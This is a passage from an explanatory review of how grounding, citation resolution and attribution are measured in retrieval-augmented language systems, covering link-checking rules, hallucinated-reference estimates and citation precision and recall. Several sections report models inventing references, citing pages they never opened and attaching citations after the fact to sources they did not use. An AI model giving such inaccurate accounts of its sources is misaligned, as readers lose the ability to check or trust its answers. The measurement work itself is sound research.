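# Measuring Grounding, Provenance and Citation Resolution in Retrieval-Augmented Language Systems

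## What does it mean for an answer to be grounded in its sources?

A retrieval-augmented language system looks up documents and has a language model use them to answer a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which stop at some date and which it may reproduce wrongly. The documents supply newer and more specific text, and citations to them let the reader check the answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way when they search the web. So do deep research agents, which search many times and write a long report with citations.

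An answer is grounded when the sources supplied to the system, or cited in the answer, support its claims. Grounding is more than one property, because a citation can go wrong at several points between the search and the finished sentence, and a test that detects one fault often misses the others.

### From question to cited answer

A chatbot's first step is deciding whether to search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Roughly 3 to 6 percent of exchanges involved a web search, depending on the platform, and the share has been rising. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. A model that searches condenses the user's message into a short query. It may send several queries, using earlier results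 to word later ones.

The system next selects passages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a typical way to do this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and put the page title at the start of each. BM25, a keyword-matching formula, retrieves the 30 best matches for a question. A second model reorders them, and the top five go to the writing model, Cohere's Command R+. That model predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, drafts an answer without citations, and then writes a version with them. It does not receive the passage ranked sixth, so a fact in that passage can enter the answer only from what the model learned in training.

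Systems attach citations at different points. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers. Among the approaches that bring in outside evidence, 58 percent retrieve documents before writing, and 18 percent write first and then look for sources that match. The rest take documents from the user's prompt or retrieve them while writing. When a system writes first, a citation cannot record where a statement came from, because the system had not yet found the source when it wrote the statement.

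*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual retrieval and generation steps in symbols. A retriever takes a collection of documents *D* and a query *Q* and returns sources *S*. A generator takes *S* and *Q* and returns a response *R* with citations *C*, and the citations on the *i*-th statement, *C<sub>i</sub>*, form a subset of *S*. That last condition is not guaranteed in a deployed system, because a language model can cite an address that no search returned.

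### Claims, citations and sources

A claim is a single checkable statement, which may be a sentence or part of one. The words next to a citation do not always state the full claim. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, an answer about penguins has a citation directly after the word "tallest", but the claim to check is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines a citation as a web address, a bibliographic reference or an attributed snippet meant to support a claim. The source is whatever the citation points to. Its length matters in practice because a reader can check a claim against one paragraph in seconds but can hardly check it against a 300-page report.

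Some sentences need no citation. Annotators working for Xu and colleagues traced the statements in a set of RAG answers to their origins. They found that 87.0 percent came from the retrieved passages, and another 9.3 percent followed from earlier statements in the same answer, such as a sum worked out from figures already given. The model's own knowledge accounted for 3.1 percent, and the rest repeated the user's question. Scoring that requires a source for every sentence will penalize statements derived from earlier ones as well as fabricated claims.

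### Six questions to ask of a citation

1. Does the source exist? In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up.
2. Does the link or identifier reach it? A page was online when the search engine indexed it, has since disappeared, and the cited address now returns an error.
3. Did the system retrieve it? A model writes the address of a real page from memory, although no search in that session returned the page.
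4. Is it on the topic? A model reported vaccine efficacy of about 91 percent against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an ophthalmology study, a case that Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, found in an audit of biomedical research agents.
5. Does it support the claim? An agent wrote that a $1 billion investment by PwC US came to about 0.5 percent of annual fee income, but the source it cited lacks that percentage. The example comes from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traced the figure to two other documents that the agent had read and left uncited.
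6. Did the system use it? A model that has the capital of Germany stored from training writes "Berlin" and then cites a retrieved page that happens to agree.

A source can exist even if its link is dead. Rao and colleagues tested 4,121 web addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent and found that 10.1 percent were dead. About two thirds of the dead ones had a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so those pages had once existed. Sources that never existed appear mostly when a model answers without searching. *MagTrace* (2026), a test of literature search on magnetic materials, found that a model without search often gave titles for which no paper could be found, and that a single search brought most of the improvement.

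A system's logs show whether it retrieved a source. *Wayfinder* (2026), a method for routing an agent's searches, keeps a cited document only if its identifier appears in the output of one of the agent's search calls. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, looks for cited sources in the agent's browsing history. The second check is stricter, because a search can return a page that the agent never opens. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19 percent of the 496 documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent of 1,458. For the unopened pages, Luna had only the search engine's snippets, with a median length of 585 characters. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of seven search-backed configurations, answers written from snippets alone had citations classed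 as unfaithful in 6.4 percent of cases, compared with 2.3 percent when the model had opened the page it cited.

The largest gap is between citations that resolve, meaning they lead to a real paper, and citations that support the claim. In Jeong's audit of 4,863 citations, only 0.7 percent failed to resolve. Of those that did resolve, 15.9 percent led to a paper that did not support the claim according to one model used as a judge, and 10.6 percent according to a judge from another model family.

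In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) scored 14 models separately on whether their links worked, whether the cited pages were on topic, and whether those pages supported the specific facts attributed to them. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7 percent of its citations were on topic, but only 47.7 percent passed the support check. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on support, at 76.8 percent. The scores come from a model judge that gives no credit when it is uncertain, so the exact levels deserve some caution. All 14 models scored lower on support than on topic.

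A model may cite a source that supports its answer without having used that source to write it, and the citation can change for reasons unrelated to content. In an experiment Khan and Bhuyan (2026) report in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. They then pasted four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and on the next run the model cited the cartoon. Other experiments test more fully whether a model used the sources it cites.

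An answer can fail on one of the six questions and still succeed on others. For example, a page that is now offline may have supported the claim when the system read it, and a web address the system recalled from memory may lead to the right paragraph.

### The "according to" test

Two people who apply a definition of support to the same sentence should get the same result. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a definition that much later work builds on, called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. Informally, a claim meets this definition if a reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [claim]".

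The formal version concerns a sentence *s* in a context *c*, where *c* consists of the preceding conversation and the time of speaking. The sentence is attributable when four conditions hold:

- The system supplies, along with *s*, a set of passages *P* from some larger collection.
- A reader can tell what *s* means in context *c*.
- That meaning, written out in full, is a standalone proposition: a declarative sentence that a reader can understand knowing only the time.
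- A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*," followed by the written-out meaning.

The middle two conditions are there because sentences in an answer depend on what precedes them for their meaning. In the running example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", and asks how old he was when it came out. The system answers, "he was 25 years old". No passage can support or contradict that sentence by itself, since "he" could be anyone. Replacing "he" with "George Harrison" is still not enough, because the sentence doesn't specify when he was 25. The checkable claim is that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released.

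A passage can support a claim through a short inference as well as through matching words. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and an album's release as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. The passage doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from the dates. Support can also depend on when the claim is written. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" follows from a passage that gives his date of death as 29 November 2001 if someone writes the claim in 2021, but contradicts the same passage if someone writes it in 2010.

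The definition is weakest on how much inference to allow. A passage may list running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and an answer may give 558 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. The "generic hearer" is an idealisation, and real annotators know different things. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each example and took the majority view. They also hid the source until the annotators had decided whether the sentence was understandable, because people who can see the source tend to fill in what the sentence leaves out. Every part of the claim had to follow from the source, so one slightly altered detail was enough to fail it.

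### Support is not truth

The test deliberately does not check whether the source is right. If a misprint in the Harrison passage dated the album to November 1978, the claim that he was 35 when it came out would then pass, because the passage would support it.

To find out which answers came from memory, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced dates in the retrieved passages with false ones and asked six models the same questions again. In the cases with a clear outcome, the models gave the false date between 84 and 99 percent of the time, although one of the larger models often added an objection. When the four larger models cited a source for a date taken from the passages, the cited passage contained that date in 86 to over 99 percent of cases, and so supported a false claim.

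Outside the laboratory, the usual problem is a weak source rather than a doctored one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a statement about inertia that cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the statement, but a physics book would be a better source. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten models on whether the answer reflected its source and whether the type of source suited the subject. A personal blog, for example, was acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources in 8.0 percent of cases but misrepresented its sources in 42.3 percent. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1 and 12.3 percent.

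The opposite case is a true claim whose citation does not support it. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document about the city's nightlife. The vaccine claim that cited an ophthalmology study is another example. Its efficacy figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text but gave the wrong identifier.

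Some metrics measure whether sources support an answer, and others measure whether the answer is true. A metric's name does not always show which it measures. In their survey, Schreieder and colleagues classify metrics that compare an answer with its sources, without assessing factual correctness, as attribution metrics. These include the commonly used citation precision and recall scores and any automatic version of the "according to" test. Correctness metrics compare the answer with a reference answer known to be right, or use people's judgements of its accuracy, so an answer with no citations can get a perfect score. The survey recommends always measuring correctness, alongside attribution or citation quality. Checks of links and search logs measure neither support nor truth. Despite its name, the "Fact Check" score of Onweller and colleagues compares each claim only with the page cited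 for it, so a claim copied accurately from a mistaken page passes.

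## How is a citation resolution rate defined and counted?

A resolution rate is the number of citations that lead to an identifiable, existing source, divided by the number tested. Computing it rarely requires judging what a source means, but published rates are hard to compare because researchers apply "resolve" to different kinds of citation and disagree about which failures to count.

### Markers, web addresses and references

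A citation may be a numbered marker, a web address, or a bibliographic entry with authors, title and year. Each has its own fraction.

| Type of citation | Numerator | Denominator | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered marker | Markers whose number matches a passage the system received | All markers in the answer | The answer and the list of passages |
| Web address | Addresses that return a page | All distinct addresses, or all citations | A request to the web server |
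| Bibliographic entry | Entries that match the record of a real work | Entries with a readable title | A database and a rule for comparing titles |

Markers are the easiest to check because a short script can compare them with the supplied passages without a model. *ALCE* (2023), a benchmark for answers with citations, requires a model to cite one or a few text passages for each statement. If the system received five passages, marker 4 resolves but marker 7 does not. A perfect score means little, though, because a system that adds marker 1 to every sentence also gets 100 percent.

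To check a web address, a script sends a request and reads the status code in the server's reply. A code of 200 means the server is returning a page, and codes in the 300s redirect the script elsewhere. A 404 means the server has no such page, a 403 means it refuses access, and a 429 means the script has sent too many requests. Some sites return a "page not found" notice with a code of 200, so a person or program has to read the page's text to catch the error.

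Bibliographic entries need a matching rule, and the choice of rule changes what counts as an error. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if the work does not exist or its author list is substantially wrong. *GhostCite* (2026) compares titles. Of 2,199,409 citations in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security, it flags 2,530 (about 0.12 percent) whose closest match had a title similarity below 0.9. The rate is higher when counted by paper. Rao and colleagues, summarizing the same work, report that 1.07 percent of the papers contained an invalid citation.

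A feature in Nature (2026) describes a reference whose title resembled that of a preprint the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac had posted in 2021. The reference listed Nature as the journal, although he had never formally published the work, and its identifier did not lead to his preprint. A lenient title rule could accept this reference, while a rule that also checks the journal or the identifier would reject it.

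Looking up a reference is more reliable than asking a language model whether it exists. *GhostCite* tested language models as citation checkers and found that they were right 38 percent of the time on average, with most doing worse than random guessing.

Many references include a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers and preprint repositories assign to a work. An identifier can resolve but lead to the wrong work. Rao and colleagues describe an early test by Alkaissi and McFarlane in which all five references from ChatGPT had invented titles and PubMed numbers that led to unrelated papers. A link check would pass those numbers. A valid DOI can also appear broken. In *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web*, Klein and Balakireva (2020) requested the same DOIs by several methods, and fewer than half of the DOIs succeeded with every method. For 13 percent, the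 server returned an error in the 400s to a HEAD request, which asks for the status code without the page. A quarter of those returned a page when requested by another method.

### How Rao and colleagues test a link

Rao and colleagues used two sets of answers. For DRBench, which has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, other researchers had already collected answers from 23 systems, and Rao and colleagues analyzed ten of these. They also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on ExpertQA, which has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Newer models have since replaced all of these systems, so the rates describe systems from 2025.

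The procedure has four steps:

1. **Extraction.** For DRBench, a script collects every string in the answer that starts like a web address. For ExpertQA, it takes the addresses from the data that each company's programming interface returns with the answer.
2. **Request.** The script sends a HEAD request. If the server replies with 403, 405 or 501, it tries again with a GET request, which asks for the whole page. It presents itself as an ordinary browser because many sites turn away automated visitors.
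3. **Classification.** An address is non-resolving if the server returns an error code in the 400s or 500s, or if the connection fails or times out. Rao and colleagues make an exception for 403, which publishers often send to automated visitors for pages that a person can open.
4. **Archive lookup.** The script searches the Wayback Machine for a copy of each non-resolving address. If the archive has a copy from any date, the address is stale. If it has none, the address is hallucinated.

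The hallucinated rate is the non-resolving rate minus the stale rate. For OpenAI's deep research agent, this is 10.1% − 6.6% = 3.5%.

Errors in extracting web addresses can be counted as hallucinations. If a script includes a closing bracket or a Chinese full stop in an address, it creates one that never existed, so the page will not load and the archive will have no copy.

Taking addresses from a programming interface raises a different problem. Rao and colleagues took GPT-5.1's addresses from a field named "sources". According to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, that field lists every address the model consulted, which is often more than the answer cites. GPT-5.1's rate on ExpertQA therefore covers many pages that a reader would never see cited. It is also a poor measure of how often the model invents addresses, since an address supplied by a search tool is more likely to be out of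 date than made up.

### What they found

Among the ten DRBench systems, the highest non-resolving rate was more than three times the lowest, and the highest hallucinated rate was more than four times the lowest. In the table, "single search" means a model that answers after one search step.

| System | Type | Addresses | Non-resolving (%) | Stale (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
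| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single search | 641 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Single search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | Deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Single search | 336 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Single search | 296 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
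| GPT-4o mini search | Single search | 402 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o search | Single search | 387 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | Deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 13.3 |

The paper's headline ranges of 5 to 18 percent non-resolving and 3 to 13 percent hallucinated come from these rates. The abstract gives 53,090 addresses for the ten systems, but the counts in the table add up to 23,269. The larger number probably includes systems that Rao and colleagues left out of the analysis.

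Rao and colleagues also found that the two deep research agents together had a hallucinated rate of 10.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight single-search models. The non-resolving rates were 16.2 and 6.8 percent. Most of the gap comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied 73 percent of the deep research addresses, at about 113 per question. OpenAI's agent had a lower hallucinated rate than six of the eight single-search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect its design.

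The four smaller OpenAI samples contain no stale addresses. Rao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models wrote addresses without using search results. The four samples have only roughly 110 dead links in total, but chance alone is unlikely to have left all of them without an archived copy. A systematic fault in how the addresses were written or extracted could produce the same pattern.

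On ExpertQA, 8.2 percent of 168,021 addresses did not resolve. The rate was 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper does not separate these unresolved addresses into stale and hallucinated ones, so the range of 3 to 13 percent hallucinated comes from DRBench alone.

Rates also varied by field, from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. The differences within a single model were larger. Claude's rate was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in healthcare and medicine. Gemini's rate in healthcare was only 5.3 percent, so the state of medical websites cannot fully explain Claude's high rate there. A field's combined rate also depends on which model supplied most of its addresses. In classical studies, the combined rate was 11.1 percent, although Claude and Gemini were both below 8 percent, because GPT-5.1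 had a rate of 13.8 percent and returned many more addresses.

### Is the hallucinated rate a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues call their hallucinated rate a conservative lower bound, which would mean that the true rate is at least as high. But the archive lookup can make the rate too high. The Wayback Machine has copies of only part of the web, so some real pages have disappeared without being archived, and the procedure classes their addresses as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this effect in a footnote, but list it among their reasons for calling the rate a lower bound.

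A short calculation shows how much the gaps could matter. Let *N* be the non-resolving rate and *S* the measured stale rate. Suppose the archive has copies of a share *a* of the real pages that have gone offline, and of none that never existed. The true stale rate is then *S*/*a*, and

true hallucinated rate = *N* − *S*/*a*.

If *a* is 0.8, the rate for OpenAI's deep research agent falls from 3.5 to about 1.9 percent, since 10.1 − 6.6/0.8 = 1.85. If *a* is 0.65, it falls almost to zero. The rate for Gemini's agent falls much less, from 13.3 to 12.0 percent when *a* is 0.8 and to 8.1 percent when *a* is 0.5. Gaps in the archive could therefore account for most of the hallucinated addresses from OpenAI's agent, but not most of those from Gemini's.

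Rao and colleagues also treat their non-resolving rates as lower bounds because their exception for 403 responses may hide some dead pages. Their follow-up suggests that it hides very few. They opened 600 ExpertQA addresses with an unclear status in an automated browser that loads pages as a person's browser would. Of the 383 that had returned a 403, 99.7 percent belonged to working sites, although most showed a paywall or a block. Claude had the highest share of 403 responses of the three models, at 17.0 percent of its addresses. If 0.3 percent of those responses came from dead pages, counting them would raise Claude's non-resolving rate by about 0.05 percentage points.

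The same follow-up found errors that make the non-resolving rate too high. About half of the addresses with connection errors led to working sites, but the main procedure counts all connection errors as failures. It also counts 429 responses outside Reddit as failures, although 99.1 percent of the 429 responses in the sample came from live pages.

Other errors lower the hallucinated rate. A made-up address counts as live if it leads to a site's home page or to a "not found" notice with a code of 200. It can also look stale if the archive saved such a notice. Because there are errors in both directions, the result is an estimate and not a bound, and Rao and colleagues call it approximate in their discussion of limitations.

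The resolution rate also depends on the test date. Rao and colleagues tested DRBench answers that others had collected earlier, so any page that went offline between collection and testing counts against the system.

### Reddit and the choice of rule

Reddit blocks visitors that send many requests in a short time, so a script that checks thousands of links gets errors for pages that exist. GPT-5.1's list contained 15,273 Reddit addresses, 18.2 percent of its total. Rao and colleagues opened some of them individually, found that they worked, and counted all the Reddit addresses as live, which gives a non-resolving rate of 8.5 percent. Excluding Reddit addresses from the calculation gives 10.4 percent, and counting them all as dead gives 26.7 percent. The highest figure is implausible given the individual checks, but the other two are defensible and differ by almost two points.

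A change of procedure can even reverse a ranking. For a separate experiment in which models corrected their own links, Rao and colleagues used a simpler tool, urlhealth, which counts only a 404 as a dead link and classes every other error as "unknown". On a subset of 435 ExpertQA questions, the non-resolving rates before correction were 16.0 percent for GPT-5.1, 6.1 percent for Gemini and 4.9 percent for Claude. Claude had the lowest rate of the three under this procedure but the highest under the main one. Recognizing fewer kinds of failure should not raise GPT-5.1's rate, so the choice of questions or addresses must also have affected the results.

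### One hundred links, six rates

Suppose an answer contains 100 different links, and a script gets these results:

- 70 return the cited page.
- 8 redirect the visitor, 5 of them to the same article at a new address and 3 to the site's home page.
- 12 return a 403.
- 4 time out, and the archive has copies of 3 of these pages.
- 6 return a 404, and the archive has copies of 4 of these pages.

The resolution rate can be anywhere from 75 to 97 percent.

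| Rule | Resolved | Tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live or blocked page or an archived copy is enough | 97 | 100 | 97.0% |
| Only a 404 is a failure | 94 | 100 | 94.0% |
| Blocked and timed-out links are left out | 78 | 84 | 92.9% |
| Timeouts and all errors except 403 are failures | 90 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Blocked and timed-out links are failures | 78 | 100 | 78.0% |
| Redirects to a home page are failures too | 75 | 100 | 75.0% |

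The same links have a resolution rate of 90 or 78 percent, depending on how failures are counted. The 90 percent row follows the main procedure of Rao and colleagues. Seven of its ten non-resolving links are stale and three are hallucinated. The 78 percent row follows Onweller and colleagues, who count 403 responses, timeouts and blocked pages as failures.

The software used to check links also affects the resolution rate. Although Onweller and colleagues used the stricter rule, at least 94 percent of links worked for 12 of their 14 models. Their program runs the scripts on a page, as a browser does, and probably gets past some of the obstacles that stop a plain request. Comparing the two audits' link rates therefore requires knowing both the rule and the software each one used.

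The resolution rate also depends on what is counted in the denominator. Rao and colleagues count each distinct URL once, whereas Onweller and colleagues score every pairing of a claim with a citation. Suppose 10 of 100 URLs are dead, each dead URL is cited for three claims, and each working URL is cited for one. Then 10 percent of the URLs are dead, but 30 of the 120 claim-citation pairs, or 25 percent, point to a dead URL. Counting pairs is closer to what a reader experiences, while counting URLs suits someone who maintains a search index.

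### References in research papers

The largest count of bibliographic entries comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* checked 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers dated from 2020 to 2025. The references come from the bibliographies of submitted papers, and an author may have found a reference with a chatbot, typed it by hand or copied it from another paper. The results therefore measure how many false references reach the scientific literature, not the share of bad citations in a retrieval-augmented system's output.

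The papers come from four collections. arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN host preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. PubMed Central holds published biomedical articles, and Zhao and colleagues used a random 10 percent sample of its recent papers.

They first looked for each title in a combined index of two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* sets out the rules. They excluded references without a title, 18.2 percent of the total. For the rest, a database record counted as a match if it met any of three conditions:

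- The two titles differ by at most three single-character edits.
- The longer title begins or ends with the shorter one, which must have at least ten letters or digits.
- The insertions and deletions needed to turn one title into the other amount to at most 10 percent of their combined length.

This matched 95.1 percent of references. GPT-4o-mini then identified entries that were not academic works, such as news articles and government reports, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33 percent. It also re-extracted titles that the software had misread, and a second search reduced the share to 1.54 percent.

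The last step was a Google Scholar search. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if they found the paper itself, or if at least three other records cited or mentioned its title. They required three because Google Scholar also creates entries from bibliographies, so a made-up reference could otherwise pass as real just because Google Scholar had indexed it from the paper that cited it.

The references left over are unmatched, which does not make them hallucinated. Papers contained unmatched references long before chatbots existed, because authors make typing errors and databases miss obscure or foreign-language publications. That background rate was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat it as the level of ordinary error and count only the increase above it as hallucination. They estimate the increase with a regression:

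*U<sub>ivt</sub>* = *α* + Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *ε<sub>t</sub>* 1{*T* = *t*} + *γ<sub>v</sub>* + *η<sub>ivt</sub>*

The variable *U<sub>ivt</sub>* is 1 if reference *i*, to a work in venue *v*, is unmatched in month *t*, and 0 if it is matched. *γ<sub>v</sub>* accounts for lasting differences between venues, since some journals are always harder to find. The indicator 1{*T* = *t*} selects the month, *α* is a constant and *η<sub>ivt</sub>* is the remaining error. The baseline month is November 2022, so *ε<sub>t</sub>* is the change since then in the probability that a reference is unmatched. The estimated number of hallucinated references in month *t* is *N<sub>t</sub>* = *R<sub>t</sub>* × *ε<sub>t</sub>*, where *R<sub>t</sub>* is the number of references that month.

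In a hypothetical month with 1,000,000 references, 6,000 are unmatched. If the background rate is 0.25 percent, ordinary errors account for 2,500 of the unmatched references, leaving an estimated 3,500 hallucinated ones. The method cannot identify which of the 6,000 are hallucinated.

For August 2025, the last month with data, the estimates were:

| Collection | Increase over the background rate | Estimated hallucinated references |
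|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The number for PubMed Central is too large to come from the sample alone. At a rate of 0.27 percent, it would correspond to about three million references in one month, while the whole sample has 19 million spread over more than five years. Zhao and colleagues must have scaled it up to the full collection.

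The 2025 total of 146,932 false references is a statistical estimate. It adds the monthly estimates through August to projections for the last four months, which come from an exponential curve fitted to those estimates. There is no list of the individual references.

The method depends on the background rate staying the same after 2022. If authors began to cite more obscure works, or if databases were slow to add the newest papers, unmatched references would increase even without hallucination. To test this, eight students searched the internet for 100 unmatched references from each collection, without using tools based on language models. In all four collections, the share they judged non-existent matched the model's prediction within the margin of error. That margin is about ten percentage points either way for samples of 100, so the check rules out a large error but not a moderate one.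 On arXiv, subfields with more signs of AI-written text also had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44, which is consistent with a link to AI use.

Zhao and colleagues consider their total conservative, mainly because they check only titles. A reference with a real title and invented authors passes, although Russinovich and colleagues would count it as hallucinated. Loose matching also lets through some invented titles that closely resemble real ones.

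The databases are becoming less reliable for checking whether a reference is real. Zhao and colleagues found that, since 2024, a growing share of references match no real publication but already appear on Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Each paper that copies such a reference brings it closer to the three mentions needed for it to count as real.

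## How is support for a claim turned into a score?

A person or a model judges whether the sources cited in each sentence of an answer support that sentence. These judgments are then summarized as two fractions. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. Researchers combine the judgments by different rules, so the same answer can get quite different scores.

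The following answer about the musician George Harrison has four sentences and cites five passages, A to E:

1. "George Harrison's first solo album was 'Wonderwall Music'." The sentence cites A, which names the album as his first.
2. "He was born in 1943 and died in 2001." The sentence cites B, which gives only the year of birth, and C, which gives only the year of death.
3. "The album came out in November 1968." The sentence cites D, which gives the date, and E, which is about another musician.
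4. "It was the soundtrack to a film." The sentence has no citation.

### Recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined both scores for an audit of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Recall is

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences that need a citation.

Annotators apply the "according to" test to all of a sentence's citations together. Sentences 1 to 3 pass and sentence 4 fails, so recall is 0.75. Liu and colleagues expect a citation for every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic". They exempt questions to the user and statements a system makes about itself.

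For precision, annotators decide whether each citation gives full, partial or no support to its sentence. The formula is

citation precision = (*T<sub>fs</sub>* + *T<sub>ps</sub>*) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of citations and *T<sub>fs</sub>* is the number that give full support. *T<sub>ps</sub>* counts partial support, but only where the sentence's citations fully support it together and none of them does so alone. In the Harrison answer, A and D give full support, B and C count as partial support, and E gives none. Precision is therefore 4/5, or 0.80.

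The condition on partial support avoids penalizing systems for combining sources, but it can also make one citation lose credit because another is missing. If the answer left out C, sentence 2 would no longer be fully supported, B would stop counting, and precision would fall to 2/4.

A system can raise either score by citing too much or too little, but the other score then falls. A system that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. A system that cited only A would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25.

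Liu and colleagues also combine the two scores into *F*<sub>1</sub>, their harmonic mean:

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The Harrison answer has an *F*<sub>1</sub> of 0.77. A combined score hides differences that matter to readers. Bing Chat had a precision of 89.5 percent and a recall of 58.7 percent, while perplexity.ai had 72.7 and 68.7 percent, yet both pairs give an *F*<sub>1</sub> of about 71 percent. Bing Chat's citations were more dependable, but it left more sentences without full support.

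### ALCE's leave-one-out rule

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automates both scores for the ALCE benchmark. It uses a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text entails another. The model's output *φ*(*p*, *s*) is 1 if it classifies passage *p* as entailing sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise. A sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and the model returns 1 for the sentence and all its cited passages joined together. ALCE averages recall over the sentences.

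The model answers only yes or no, so it cannot label a citation as partial support. ALCE instead tests what happens when it leaves a citation out. Citation *c* of sentence *s* is irrelevant if both of these hold:

- *φ*(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the citation does not support the sentence alone.
- *φ*(the other citations, *s*) = 1, so the rest support the sentence without it.

A citation scores 1 for precision if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Passages B and C support sentence 2 together but not separately, so each scores 1. Passage E does not support sentence 3, and D supports it without E, so E scores 0. Recall is again 0.75 and precision 0.80.

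ALCE and the human procedure score overlapping sources differently. Suppose sentence 2 also cited a passage F that, like B, gives only the year of birth. If either B or F were removed, the remaining two passages would still support the sentence, so ALCE would class both B and F as irrelevant and the sentence's precision would be 1/3. Yet removing both would leave the year of birth without a source. All three citations count under the rule of Liu and colleagues.

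Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule wrongly penalizes some citations that partially support a claim. When they compared it with human labels, about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were in fact relevant.

Changing the scoring rule can change scores substantially. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports results under both ALCE's metric and its own revision of that metric. In one prompting set-up, GPT-3.5-turbo's precision was 39.5 percent under ALCE and 72.3 percent under the revision, while its recall rose only from 23.7 to 26.1 percent. Llama-3-8B had the second-lowest precision of seven models under ALCE and the highest under the revision.

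### Graded support at TREC 2025

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a long-running series of evaluations organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research groups run their systems on the same questions and submit the answers, which NIST's assessors judge. Each submitted set of answers is called a "run".

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 design. The organizers supplied 105 questions, called narratives, that each describe a broad interest in a few sentences. One is about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business. Answers could have up to 400 words, and each sentence needed its own citations to segments of web pages from a fixed collection. Groups could search the collection themselves or write from the organizers' ranked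 list. NIST received 51 runs of the first type and 25 of the second.

Assessors gave each sentence one of three grades:

- **Full support (1).** The cited segment supports everything in the sentence.
- **Partial support (0.5).** The segment supports some of the sentence. For example, one answer said that Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates but that racial inequality remains a critical concern. The cited segment mentions Robinson's entry into baseball but does not establish the whole sentence.
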